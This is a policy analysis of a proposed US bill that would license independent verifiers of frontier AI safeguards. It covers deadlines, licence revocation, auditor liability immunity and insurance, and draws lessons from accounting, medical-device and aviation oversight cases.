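Suppose Larkfield has grown into a very large developer, and in January its IVO reports that the safeguards are acceptable. On 1 June the IVO concludes that this is no longer true, because a new test shows that the model scores 88% on the virus questions when it doesn't refuse and has a search tool. The bill requires a supplemental report within seven days:

| Deadline | Step |
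|---|---|
| 8 June | The IVO reports to the Under Secretary and Larkfield at the same time, and states whether the problem threatens an imminent catastrophe |
| 15 June | Larkfield tells the IVO what it has done or will do |
| 22 June | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough |
| 29 June | Larkfield sends its response and the IVO's opinion to the Under Secretary |

If the IVO decides that the danger is imminent, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model by provisional order for up to 45 days, and violating the order can cost $10 million a day. All of these time limits start when the IVO reaches its conclusion, however long it has had the evidence, so an IVO that wanted to please its client could prolong its analysis.

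The bill has surprisingly few provisions for a danger that is serious but not imminent. An IVO must list the corrective actions it recommends, and Larkfield must describe its response, but the bill doesn't explicitly require Larkfield to carry them out. Larkfield could be fined for failing to reply or for lying in its reply, but apparently not for replying honestly that it disagrees and will do nothing. The Under Secretary could close this gap through the licensing rules, which must cover when corrective action is mandatory.

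The Under Secretary can also order a fresh assessment at any time to check an earlier finding, see whether a developer made the promised changes, or follow up a serious incident. The wording appears to let the Under Secretary assign this to a different IVO. That would be close to Gujarat's repeat measurements, but those were routine, whereas the Under Secretary could go years without ordering a recheck.

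### Losing a licence

The Under Secretary must revoke a licence if the IVO's plan was misleading, if the IVO strayed from it in ways that seriously impair its work, if its methods have become obsolete, or if it has lost its independence. An IVO also loses its licence if models it verified turn out not to have acceptable safeguards, unless it can show that it identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to apply.

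This gives an IVO a reason to care whether its conclusions are right, because a reassessment could expose the failure even if no disaster has happened. It also gives the IVO a reason to protect itself by listing every weakness it can think of, and a report with 60 warnings may be less useful than one with three. Requiring the recommended remedy to have been adequate should limit this, since a vague warning wouldn't be enough for the IVO to keep its licence.

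Revocation may be too severe for officials to use. When Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, collapsed in 2002, the number of giant accounting firms fell from five to four. Three years later, prosecutors settled with KPMG for $456 million over illegal tax shelters instead of indicting it, and many observers thought the prosecutors feared losing another firm. If there were only two or three IVOs, an Under Secretary would face the same problem. The bill doesn't list milder penalties for an IVO, such as a fine or a ban on new clients, although the regulations could add some.

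The Government Accountability Office, which investigates federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many IVOs have licences, whether they can meet demand, what stops new ones from entering the market, and how independent they are in practice. The first report would be due within a year of enactment, probably before any IVO has finished an assessment, so later reports would matter more.

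### The bill's prospects

The bill, H.R. 9925, has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. It was introduced on 23 July and referred to two House committees, with no further action by early September (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). In August one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, was still pressing for a committee to take it up and for new language on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In the Senate, Republicans blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

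President Trump's opposition is well documented but less specific than some accounts suggest. *Trump says Congress wants to regulate AI industry ‘out of business’* (Rozen, 2026), a Reuters report, confirms the remark in its headline, which Trump made to Punchbowl News in August. The report mentions a bill for independent security audits as background but does not quote Trump naming the FRONTIER Act. In September he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). About two weeks later he announced the voluntary accord described in Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

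H.R. 9925 will lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. If it lapses, its sponsors could reintroduce it in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalls that before the election Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if his party lost its majority. She also notes that AI is one of the few subjects with support in both parties. A bill would need broad support from both to survive a veto, because an override takes two-thirds of each chamber.

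### Auditing without a licence

Illinois will rely on developers to pick a competent auditor. This avoids a new bureaucracy and lets audits start on a fixed date. But if the attorney general finds that an audit was worthless, the state can pursue only the developer, and the auditor can keep taking clients.

The FRONTIER Act might end the Illinois audit because it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas, including outside audits of catastrophic risk. Roll Call describes a three-year ban on state laws about AI development, but the bill as introduced contains no such time limit. It is unclear whether "new" exempts a law that Illinois enacted before Congress acted. If it doesn't, the state's audit duty would end as soon as the bill became law, a year before the federal compliance audit began and even longer before any IVO started work. Objections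 to replacing state rules date from the June draft of the legislation. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued then that states should continue to lead, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Anthropic has circulated a confidential draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), this bill too would require no licence for evaluators, and the government could block a model only after persuading a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary could act first and defend the order later. Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted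 was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite. Requiring a court's approval protects developers from a hasty or vindictive official, but there is no similar justification for leaving evaluators unlicensed, which lets the companies decide who is fit to judge them.

Auditors under the White House accord don't need a licence either. Stan reports that Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the deadlines with the companies. The published commitments don't give the task force the right to reject an auditor.

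### Designation in Europe and testing by government

The EU's notified bodies already work under something like a licence. A national authority checks a body's competence, independence and staff before designating it, and can later restrict, suspend or withdraw the designation. The European Commission can also investigate if it doubts that a body is still competent, which helps because a national authority might be lenient with a firm that brings business to its country. Under the AI Act, some of a body's certificates can remain valid for nine months after it loses its designation, if the national authority confirms that the systems are safe and another body takes responsibility for them. The FRONTIER Act has no such arrangement, so withdrawal would be more disruptive under it.

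Stricter entry tests for the organisations that assess medical devices in the EU, called notified bodies, probably removed some poor assessors, but for several years there weren't enough good ones. After a French company was found to have filled breast implants with industrial silicone, the EU began sending joint teams from the Commission and other member states to examine notified bodies. The number of these bodies fell from roughly 80 to fewer than 60 within a few years. New device rules then made every remaining body apply again. Only about 20 had succeeded when the rules took effect in May 2021, and in 2023 the EU had to give manufacturers until 2027 or 2028 to get many older devices recertified.

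A government could also do the testing itself, as in the voluntary programme that President Trump ordered in June 2026. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have a bill that would put a testing programme in the Department of Energy. Hawley told Roll Call that the administration was already doing some of this informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it".

The great advantage of having the government test models itself is that the tester has no paying client. But the government would have to hire enough specialists to examine every important model, and the tests wouldn't show whether a company's managers ignore their own safety staff. A public team that instead repeated a sample of private auditors' tests would need far fewer people, and its members would gain the skills to judge the auditors.

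### What inspection achieved after Enron

American accounting firms used to inspect each other. Deloitte gave Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, a favourable review that came out as Enron was collapsing. In 2002 Congress replaced this system for auditors of listed companies with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The board registers audit firms, inspects a selection of their files, and can fine a firm or bar it from auditing listed companies. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, and the others at least once every three years. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) appoints the board's members and approves its rules and budget.

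In *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality* (2011), DeFond and Lennox counted more than 600 small firms that stopped auditing listed companies after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. These firms had worse inspection and disciplinary records than the firms that stayed. Their former clients were more likely to get a warning from the new auditor that the company might not survive, which suggests that the old auditor had been too lenient.

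Better evidence that inspection itself changes behaviour comes from outside the United States, because some governments refused to let American inspectors in. Lamoreaux (2016), in *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?*, compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the US. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect issued more warnings about failing companies, reported more weaknesses in financial controls, and had clients whose profits showed fewer signs of manipulation than auditors it couldn't inspect. These differences didn't exist before inspections began. Investors seem to have noticed the inspections, since Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2020), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, found that share prices reacted more strongly to companies' earnings announcements once their auditors came under inspection.

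But inspectors still judged that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinions in 46% of the audits examined in 2023 and 39% in 2024. For the four largest firms, the rates were 26% and 20%. These rates overstate the problem, because inspectors deliberately choose risky audits and an opinion can be correct even when the auditor gathered too little evidence. But they are high for a profession that has had standards for a century and inspections for two decades.

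For a long time, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board rarely punished the American auditors it inspected. The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, reported in 2019 that the board's inspectors had found 808 seriously defective audits by the four largest American firms over 16 years. The board had brought 18 cases against those firms or their staff and collected $6.5 million in fines. Inspection can still work without many fines, because auditors don't want a bad report, but only if clients or the public care about it.

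Companies probably don't use public inspection reports to choose their auditors. *Auditing the Auditors* (Lennox and Pittman, 2010) found that clients had moved between firms in response to the old peer reviews but did not respond to the reports of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The public reports don't name the companies whose audits were deficient. The board also keeps its criticisms of a firm's quality controls secret if the firm fixes the problems within 12 months. This encourages firms to fix them, but investors never learn which firms had them.

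An AI regulator would have an easier job in one respect. An IVO with six clients would write at least 12 regular reports a year. If officials re-examined three of them at random, they would have a 25% chance of catching a single bad one, slightly above the 20% at which leniency stopped paying in the invented example in the chapter on paying the auditor. If the IVO wrote one bad report every year, the chance of catching at least one within four years would be

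1 − 0.75^4 ≈ 68%

assuming that officials recognise a bad report when they see one. The FRONTIER Act gives them access to an IVO's unredacted reports and supporting material, which must be kept for five years. It doesn't require them to look at any of it on a schedule, as the PCAOB has to.

### How much power Congress can give a private body

The US Constitution limits what Congress can delegate to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers help set wages and hours for their competitors. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, it upheld a revised law under which producers proposed prices and a federal commission could approve or change them. Courts still apply roughly the same rule, that a private body may advise or assist a government agency as long as the agency stays in charge and makes the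 final decision.

In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (June 2025), the Supreme Court applied this rule to a private company that helps run a fund for telephone and internet service. The company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission decides how much to collect. The court upheld the arrangement six to three.

Enforcement by private bodies is more contentious. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court temporarily stopped FINRA, the private body that polices stockbrokers, from expelling a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. Expulsion would have put the firm out of business, so a review afterwards might not have helped. Appeals courts disagreed about a private authority that enforces safety rules in horse racing. One objected that the authority could investigate and punish people without enough federal control,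 while two others upheld the scheme. In June 2025 the Supreme Court told the appeals courts to reconsider all three horse-racing cases in light of the *Consumers' Research* ruling.

The FRONTIER Act probably stays within this limit. IVOs write reports, but only the Secretary can stop a model, and only the Attorney General or state attorneys general can sue for penalties. The Under Secretary approves each IVO's methods in advance. The weak rules on corrective action also help, because a private body isn't exercising much public power if developers can ignore its recommendations. If regulations made those recommendations binding as soon as an IVO signed them, a developer would have a much better case. Congress could avoid the problem by letting the Under Secretary review a recommendation and adopt it as a government order. The developer would then have to obey, and the public would know which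 official made the decision.

### Incumbents, expertise and capture

Critics of licensing argue that it protects firms already in the market. An established accounting firm can spend months on paperwork, but a group of five good researchers may not be able to. The 600 small firms that left company auditing and the shortage of medical-device assessors show that this effect is real. But DeFond and Lennox's results show that losing the weakest auditors can be beneficial, and the garage studies give little reason to want many auditors competing for the same clients. The FRONTIER Act lets small specialist groups work as subcontractors to an IVO that remains responsible for the result. That helps them get work, but the IVO decides whom to hire. A provisional licence limited to one kind of risk, such as biological weapons, would let small groups enter the market more independently.

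The objection that regulators lack the skill to judge auditors is stronger. To decide whether "every element" of a plan is adequate, officials need to understand the tests almost as well as the applicant does. The PCAOB partly solved this by collecting fees from listed companies and using them to pay experienced auditors more than the civil service could. The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary charge developers for the cost of registering them but includes no such fee for licensing IVOs, so the licensing office would depend on annual funding from Congress. Without its own experts, the office might approve any plan that looked professional. Repeat tests would reduce the need for expertise, because officials can see that two teams got different scores even if they couldn't have designed the test, but they would still need someone who could work out which team was right.

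Capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, is a risk at both levels, since developers could influence the IVOs and the IVOs could influence the Under Secretary's office. The PCAOB had a scandal of this kind. KPMG recruited people from the board, and PCAOB staff leaked confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine, which let the firm revise its files before the inspections. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019. In a field as small as AI evaluation, officials and IVO staff would often be former colleagues, so a rule on how soon they can move between the office and the IVOs would matter more than in accounting.

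Politicians can weaken a regulator too. In 2025 the House voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its work to the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate. The FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary might have less protection than the PCAOB's board, because one cabinet member would appoint the Under Secretary, while the SEC's several commissioners appoint the board.

The bill lets state attorneys general who sign up sue a developer even if federal officials do nothing, but it doesn't require the Under Secretary to publish an IVO's plan or the reasons for granting, refusing or revoking a licence. Publishing the plans, with any test questions removed, would let outside researchers point out a weak method before anyone relied on it, and an official who had approved a bad plan would have to explain why.

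## Deciding who answers when an audited system causes harm

A regulator that revokes a bad auditor's licence protects the public in future, but does nothing for people whom a dangerous system has already hurt. Legal liability covers their compensation, and a court decides who owes it. An administrative penalty is a fine for breaking a rule, and the money goes to the state. The officials and legislators who set up the auditing system bear political responsibility, so they may have to explain themselves and can lose their jobs. Each of the three requires different proof, and a disaster can easily lead to one without the others.

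### Following one harm up the chain

Suppose the FRONTIER Act, the House bill that would license auditors known as IVOs, has become law. The IVO hired by Larkfield, the hypothetical developer, has twice reported that the company's safeguards are acceptable. A customer then uses Larkfield's model to help spread a virus that kills 60 people, and one victim's daughter wants to know whom she can sue.

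Larkfield is the obvious defendant. The text from the U.S. House of Representatives leaves generally applicable state law in place, so she can sue for negligence. No clause makes a clean assessment a defence. She has to prove that Larkfield probably failed to take reasonable care, and that her father would probably have lived if it had. Larkfield would reply that a criminal caused the deaths and could have found the same help elsewhere.

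The attorney general has an easier case. Private plaintiffs must show a concrete injury, but government agencies can act on a risk before anyone is hurt, as Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024) explain in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*. If Larkfield had withheld records from its IVO, it could owe up to $1 million a day even if nobody had died, though the daughter would receive none of that money.

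She would probably lose a suit against the government. *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984) arose from a fire that killed most of the people aboard a Boeing 707. The Supreme Court held that nobody could sue over the Federal Aviation Administration's decision to spot-check aircraft designs instead of inspecting them fully, because Congress had kept the government's immunity for policy judgements of this kind. The same immunity would probably cover an Under Secretary's decision to approve an IVO's methods. Congress could still summon the Under Secretary to explain that decision, but its members would start with only the redacted reports.

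### The bill's immunity for licensed auditors

The remaining party is the IVO, and without a special rule, the daughter would have a plausible claim against it. American courts have been reluctant to let outsiders who lost only money sue accountants over careless audits, but they are more willing to allow suits when someone is physically hurt. In 1969, a California appeals court let a woman sue the Hearst Corporation after she slipped in shoes that carried its *Good Housekeeping* seal of approval.

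The bill would block such a claim. If the IVO had a licence when it assessed the model, it would be immune from all claims, under federal and state law, for losses related to a catastrophe that the model caused. The only exception covers death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's "willful misconduct", a term the bill borrows from a law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products. The daughter would have to prove that the IVO acted:

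1. intentionally, to achieve a wrongful purpose;
2. knowing that it had no legal or factual justification;
3. in disregard of a known or obvious risk so great that the harm was highly likely to outweigh the benefit.

An IVO that skipped half its tests to finish before a holiday would be immune, because it would have been careless and perhaps reckless but had no wrongful purpose. The RISE Act, a separate U.S. Senate bill, would protect AI developers from some claims over errors when professionals use their products, but not if the developers were reckless.

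The daughter would also need "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". She couldn't demand the IVO's files until a judge had ruled on the IVO's motion to dismiss the case. But to survive that motion, she would need to describe facts about what the IVO knew and intended, and most of those facts would be in the files. She couldn't get the files through a freedom-of-information request either.

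The exception doesn't cover property damage. If an IVO deliberately wrote a false report and the model then caused $5 billion of damage without injuring anyone, the owners of the damaged property could recover nothing from the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from knowingly misrepresenting important facts but sets no fine for doing so. An IVO that lied would risk losing its licence and would probably also risk prosecution under older laws against false statements to the government.

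Legislators could easily miss the immunity clause, because the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the fines for developers and the ban on misrepresentation but leaves it out. The discussion draft that preceded the bill already included a liability shield, as Zweifel-Keegan noted in *A view from DC*.

### Would anyone do the work without it?

The best argument for immunity is that no sensible firm would do the work without it. A single catastrophe could bring claims for billions of dollars, while an IVO might earn a few million dollars a year from each client. If the developer went bankrupt, victims would seek compensation from the IVO. The firms best able to pay, such as the large accounting networks, might decline the work because they would have the most to lose.

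An IVO couldn't count on insurance either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites reports that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked American regulators to let them limit cover for AI mistakes. According to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, insurers can't price the risk because they can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist.

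The argument against immunity is that an auditor chosen and paid by the developer would have less reason to be careful. An IVO could still lose its licence, but only if officials noticed its mistake and were willing to act. Victims would also lose a source of compensation, and the public would lose the documents and testimony that a lawsuit can bring out. The vaccine law at least set up a compensation fund for people injured by the products it protects. The FRONTIER Act borrows that law's definition of misconduct but creates no fund.

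### Caps and compulsory insurance

Legislators could choose something between full liability and near-total immunity. To compare the options, suppose that an IVO could run extra tests for $500,000, which would cut the chance of a $10 billion disaster from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The tests prevent an expected loss of

0.0005 × $10 billion = $5 million

so they are well worth running. Whether the IVO gains from running them depends on how much of the loss it would have to pay:

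| Arrangement | Most the IVO side could pay | Expected saving from the tests |
|---|---|---|
| Full liability, and the IVO can pay it all | $10 billion | $5 million |
| Full liability, but the IVO owns only $20 million | $20 million | $10,000 |
| Liability capped at $100 million | $100 million | $50,000 |
| Compulsory insurance of $1 billion | $1 billion | $500,000 |
| Immunity | $0 | $0 |

These figures are invented, but they suggest that ordinary liability would do little to make a small IVO more careful about a huge disaster, because the IVO can't lose more than it owns. Immunity therefore gives up less deterrence than its critics fear. But if Larkfield were bankrupt, immunity would deprive each of the 60 families of about $333,000, their share of the $20 million the IVO could otherwise pay.

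Compulsory insurance breaks even in this example only at $1 billion, and only if the insurer notices the extra tests and lowers the premium to match. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance unless their government takes on the liability, but it doesn't set an amount. A liability cap can also depend on how negligent the auditor was. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed, Germany raised the limit on what the auditor of a listed company owes its client for ordinary negligence from €4 million to €16 million, and removed the limit for gross negligence.

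The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* proposes insuring the developer instead, so that whoever assesses the risk also stands to lose money from it. The institute has also argued that an insurer covering a whole neighbourhood gains more from fire-resistant houses than any single owner does, because fires spread. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests that regulators could require developers to hold a minimum amount of catastrophe cover, as they do for nuclear plants.

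American nuclear operators each carry about $500 million of private insurance and must contribute to a shared pool after a serious accident, which brings total coverage to roughly $16 billion. Frontier developers could probably afford a similar arrangement, and each would then have a reason to worry about careless competitors. But nuclear operators had decades to build that system, and CSIS estimates that even the cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature.

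### TÜV Rheinland and the breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants worldwide. EU law required a notified body to check the company before it could sell them, and PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. Around 2000, PIP's managers began filling some of the implants with cheap industrial silicone. They hid their purchases of the silicone and falsified invoices.

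Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach*, count eight visits by TÜV to PIP between 1998 and 2008. PIP knew about every visit in advance, and TÜV never examined an implant or audited the business records. French authorities uncovered the fraud in 2010 and PIP went bankrupt the same year, so the women looked for someone else to sue. Some tried surgeons and clinics, and others tried health agencies or PIP's insurer, Allianz. The Allianz policy was of little use to foreign patients because it covered only operations in France.

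Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, sought €40,000 in damages from TÜV. A German appeal court held that TÜV owed her no duty because certification was meant to let the manufacturer sell its products. In *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union disagreed, saying that certification was meant to protect patients. But it also found that a notified body such as TÜV had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. It had to investigate only if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The court left the question of whether a patient could claim damages to national law.

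Schmitt lost in Germany a few months later because nothing in her case showed that TÜV had received such a warning. In France, a court in Toulon found TÜV liable in 2013 and awarded 1,700 women a provisional €3,000 each, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP*. An appeal court cleared TÜV in 2015, but the Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, threw out that decision in 2018 and sent the case to Paris (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2021).

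The most important evidence was in PIP's accounts, which were open to TÜV's auditors. The Cour de cassation's *Arrêt n° 301 FS-B* (2023) noted that the accounts showed PIP had bought too little approved gel for the number of implants it made, and none in 2004. That was enough to justify a surprise visit. The court's companion ruling, *Arrêt n° 299* (2023), found that an appeal court had contradicted itself by holding TÜV responsible from April 2001 while dating the fraud from late 2002 and saying that TÜV should have noticed the discrepancy at an audit in November 2004. These dates matter because a woman who received her implants before TÜV should have noticed anything has a much weaker claim against it.

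TÜV therefore ended up paying for some of the harm, but slowly. In January 2024, nearly 14 years after the fraud came to light, a court ordered it to pay more than €10 million to 605 of 1,319 claimants, or about €17,000 each, according to Implant Register's *Testing company to pay more than ten million euros* (2024). TÜV's lawyer recommended an appeal. PIP's founder received a four-year prison sentence. The case heavily influenced the EU's new rules on medical devices, according to Mezher's *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* (2017). Those rules require surprise audits at least every five years.

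The immunity in the FRONTIER Act would have left these women with nothing from TÜV, which was at worst negligent. The case also undermines the claim that auditors can't survive liability, since TÜV Rheinland is still in business. However, it is a large company, and the awards so far are small next to a billion-dollar catastrophe. An AI auditor could make the same comparison as the French judges, using computing power instead of gel. If a developer's bills show far more computing than its declared training runs would need, the auditor should ask what the rest was used for.

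### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates much of the work of certifying an aircraft to the manufacturer's own employees. Boeing had about 1,500 employees in this role, overseen by about 45 people at the FAA. By late 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the 91 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing. The employees acted for the government but depended on Boeing for their salaries and promotions, which made their work a first-party check. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure.

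Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down when a single sensor gave a false reading. In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated by mistake, and found the result "catastrophic". Congressional investigators later found that at least four of the Boeing employees acting for the FAA knew about this result and that none of them told the agency. Boeing also made the software more powerful during development, and FAA officials who approved pilot training didn't know the full extent of the change. Mistaken activations of MCAS later caused two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, that killed 346 people.

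In 2021, Boeing agreed to a $2.5 billion settlement with the Justice Department. Most of the money went to airlines, and $500 million was for the victims' families. Boeing also accepted liability for compensating the families of those killed in the second crash. The FAA paid no damages, but its leaders had to answer to Congress, whose investigators blamed both Boeing's concealment and the agency's weak oversight. In 2020, Congress required the FAA to approve individual employees for delegated work and made it illegal for managers to interfere with them. The agency had also taken back the final safety sign-off on each new 737 MAX, but in September 2025 it began letting Boeing sign off on some of them again.

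The families could recover far more than PIP's victims because Boeing could pay, so it hardly mattered whether the checkers had immunity. An AI auditor's liability likewise matters most when a disaster bankrupts the developer. But the prospect of paying billions didn't make Boeing careful enough, and suing the 1,500 employees who did the checking would only have made checkers harder to recruit. They needed a safe way to report what they had seen to the FAA, which needed enough engineers to act on it.

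### PricewaterhouseCoopers and Facebook

Facebook's 2012 settlement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) required outside assessments of its privacy controls. Facebook chose PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC) to do them, and the FTC received the reports. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 was favourable. During that period, Facebook learned that a researcher had collected data through a quiz app and passed it to Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy. The data covered up to 87 million people. PwC had based much of its work on what Facebook's managers said about their controls, and the public version of its report did not mention the episode.

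PwC did notice at least one problem when, in 2013, it found only "limited evidence" that Facebook had checked whether device makers with access to users' data were following its rules. The FTC had this finding for years but removed it from the version of the assessment it released. The public learned of it in 2018 through correspondence with Senator Ron Wyden. Until then, outsiders could not ask what the FTC had done with PwC's useful warning.

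In 2019, Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion penalty, which went to the Treasury. A separate $725 million settlement later paid users about $30 on average for each approved claim, but most eligible users never filed one. PwC appears to have paid nothing. Under the FTC's new order, the agency can approve or remove the assessor, who must gather evidence independently instead of relying mainly on managers' statements. Facebook's chief executive must also personally certify compliance, and a false certification can lead to criminal penalties.

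Neither capped liability nor insurance would have helped much here, because each user's loss was small and hard to prove. The immunity in the FRONTIER Act would not have applied either, since a privacy breach isn't a catastrophe under its definition. In cases like this the regulator has to act on its own, which it can do only if it reads the reports it receives.

In *Liability Rules and Standards*, the NTIA, an agency of the US Commerce Department, asks whether auditors should be liable for faulty audits to the public, as "public fiduciaries", as well as to their clients. PwC's case suggests that such a duty should at least require auditors to tell the regulator promptly about any serious finding, instead of leaving it on one page of a long report.

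### Should a clean audit protect the developer?

Some proposals would protect the developer as well as the auditor. Under a plan by the policy writer Dean Ball, described in *Liability for Misuse of Models*, a developer could opt into private certification and avoid liability when customers misuse its models. The victim's daughter would then probably lose her claim against Larkfield. Fathom, the non-profit behind California's failed SB 813, takes a similar approach. Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reports that companies would agree to a higher standard of care in an area such as children's safety in return for some legal protection.

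Such a trade can persuade companies to accept an audit that no law requires, and it rewards a company that took reasonable care but was unlucky. It also makes a clean report far more valuable. If one could save Larkfield $1 billion in damages, the company would have an even stronger reason to look for a lenient auditor. If auditors were also immune, the trade could leave nobody to compensate the victims.

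The Supreme Court's rulings on medical devices suggest a sensible limit on shielding audited companies from lawsuits. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court held that the regulator's full approval of a device, which took an average of 1,200 hours of review, blocks most state-law suits against the manufacturer. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), it had refused that protection to a device that went through a much lighter procedure, which took about 20 hours. An IVO's report is a private opinion that no official has to approve, so it is a much weaker reason to take away a victim's right to sue.

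Connecticut has adopted a narrower rule. The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) sets up a pilot program from October 2027 to March 2031 with up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). A developer can show its verification to a court only when a private party sues over injury or property damage, and only if the harm is one the IVO checked for. The state can still bring enforcement cases as if the verification didn't exist. A developer loses this benefit if it was reckless, misled the IVO or failed to make a correction the IVO required.

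This is close to how negligence law already works. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already have legal weight because American courts ask what was reasonable, which may be more than the industry usually does. A careful recent audit would help Larkfield show that it acted reasonably, but a jury could still learn that the IVO had asked each question only once and counted refusals as wrong answers. An audit that found a problem could help the victims just as much, since it would show that Larkfield knew about it.

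Connecticut treats hiring software in much the same way. According to DCI Consulting's *Connecticut's New AI Law*, an employer can't defend itself against a discrimination claim by saying it used an automated tool. But it can point to its anti-bias testing, and the court may then consider how good and recent the tests were, what they covered and what they found.

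## How regulators' remits grow and how to recognise it

Legislatures usually describe a regulator's remit in broad terms, and officials then spend decades working out what those terms cover. Many agencies end up doing things no legislator had in mind when voting for the law. Some of this growth is adaptation to new circumstances, and some is mission creep. Voters who dislike an adaptation can blame the legislators who passed the law, but they can't do the same for mission creep because the legislators never voted for it.

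### Why remits grow

A broadly worded statute allows a regulator's remit to grow, but only if someone wants it to. Since 1934, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has had power to make many rules that are "necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection of investors". Lee's *Beyond Agency Core Mission* points out that this phrase seems to put the public interest on an equal footing with investors' interests, which could justify a wide range of rules. Yet most people still think the SEC should only protect investors.

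Gellhorn and Verkuil (1999), in *Controlling Chevron-Based Delegations*, name presidents, congressional committees, interest groups and the agencies themselves as sources of growth in regulators' remits. In 1994, President Clinton ordered federal agencies to consider whether their decisions placed more pollution on minority communities. Three years later, a licensing board at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission relied on that order to reject a site in Louisiana, although the site met the usual criteria on safety and surroundings. But the order stated that it was "intended only to improve the internal management of the executive branch", and a president can't enlarge an agency's statutory powers anyway.

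Deadlock among legislators can have the same effect. The Glass-Steagall Act of 1933 separated ordinary banking from investment banking. Large banks wanted Congress to relax it, but insurance agents and small banks blocked every attempt. The Federal Reserve then changed its own regulation. It had let a bank's holding company own a securities firm only if at least 90% of the firm's activities were ones the law allowed banks to do. It lowered the figure to 75%, which allowed large investment banks to qualify. Gellhorn and Verkuil thought the change might well be good policy, but objected that the Federal Reserve had settled a question Congress had considered and left alone.

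They also doubt that presidents or legislators will restrain an agency whose growth suits them. Gellhorn had advised the tobacco industry on this area of law, which matters because one of the article's main examples is an attempt to regulate tobacco.

A more familiar explanation is that the agency wants the bigger budget and greater prestige that a larger remit can bring. But Lee cites the political scientist James Q. Wilson, who found that agencies often resist new tasks that don't fit their culture. Officials may therefore be keener to expand their existing work than to take on something unfamiliar.

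Recruitment could strengthen that tendency. Topel (2023), in *Agency, Activism, and the Expansion of the Regulatory State*, builds a mathematical model in which people who want more regulation are drawn to work for regulators. In the model, courts and politicians know about this bias and try to correct for it, but agencies still regulate too much on average. The excess is largest where oversight is weak and the problem does little harm. This result follows from assumptions about who joins an agency, so it explains how staff could cause mission creep but doesn't measure how often they do.

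New technology can also fall outside the clear remit of any existing agency. In a private market, another firm can enter to meet unmet demand, but creating a regulator requires a new law. Meanwhile, the agency with the nearest powers comes under pressure to act. For example, the Federal Trade Commission began using its general power over unfair and deceptive practices to penalise companies for careless computer security. Critics objected that cybersecurity was not one of its missions, but a federal appeals court upheld its authority in 2015.

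### The case for adaptation

Lee thinks complaints about mission creep often assume a "core mission" that no statute contains. People tend to treat an agency's original duties as its mission and later duties as a distraction, even when Congress assigned the later ones. American law gives older duties no general priority. Lee is mainly concerned with duties that Congress has clearly assigned, and leaves the limits of an agency's own interpretation for separate treatment.

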